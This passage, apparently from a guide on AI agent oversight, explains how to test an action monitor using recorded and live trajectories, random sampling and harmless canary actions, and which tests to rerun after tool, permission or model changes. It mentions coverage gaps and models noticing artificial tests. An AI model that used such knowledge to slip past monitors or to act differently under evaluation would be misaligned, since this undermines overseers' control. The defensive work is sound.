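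Testing the monitor on recorded trajectories avoids this problem, because no agent is acting. But a recording can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked, so some live tests are still necessary. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that even tasks from real use can look artificial when the simulated tool responses are inconsistent, and that newer models are better at noticing this.

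Once the monitor is in use, the developer should keep reviewing a random sample of both flagged and unflagged actions. The developer could also test every route an agent can use by sending harmless actions that the monitor ought to flag. These tests would reveal gaps in coverage like those METR and Redwood found.

The results hold only for the system that the developer tested. A new tool can make a familiar command do something different, and a wider permission can make an old mistake more costly. Each kind of change calls for its own tests:

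| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New tool | Matched pairs for each effect the tool can have, and whether its calls reach the monitor |
| Wider permissions | Pairs on ownership, environment and reversibility, with thresholds recalculated for the greater possible loss |
| New trusted destination | Pairs that send permitted and forbidden data there |
| New agent model | Fresh trajectories from that model, because it may make different mistakes |
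| New monitor model or instructions | The full set of pairs, a new set of held-out cases and a sample of ordinary traffic |
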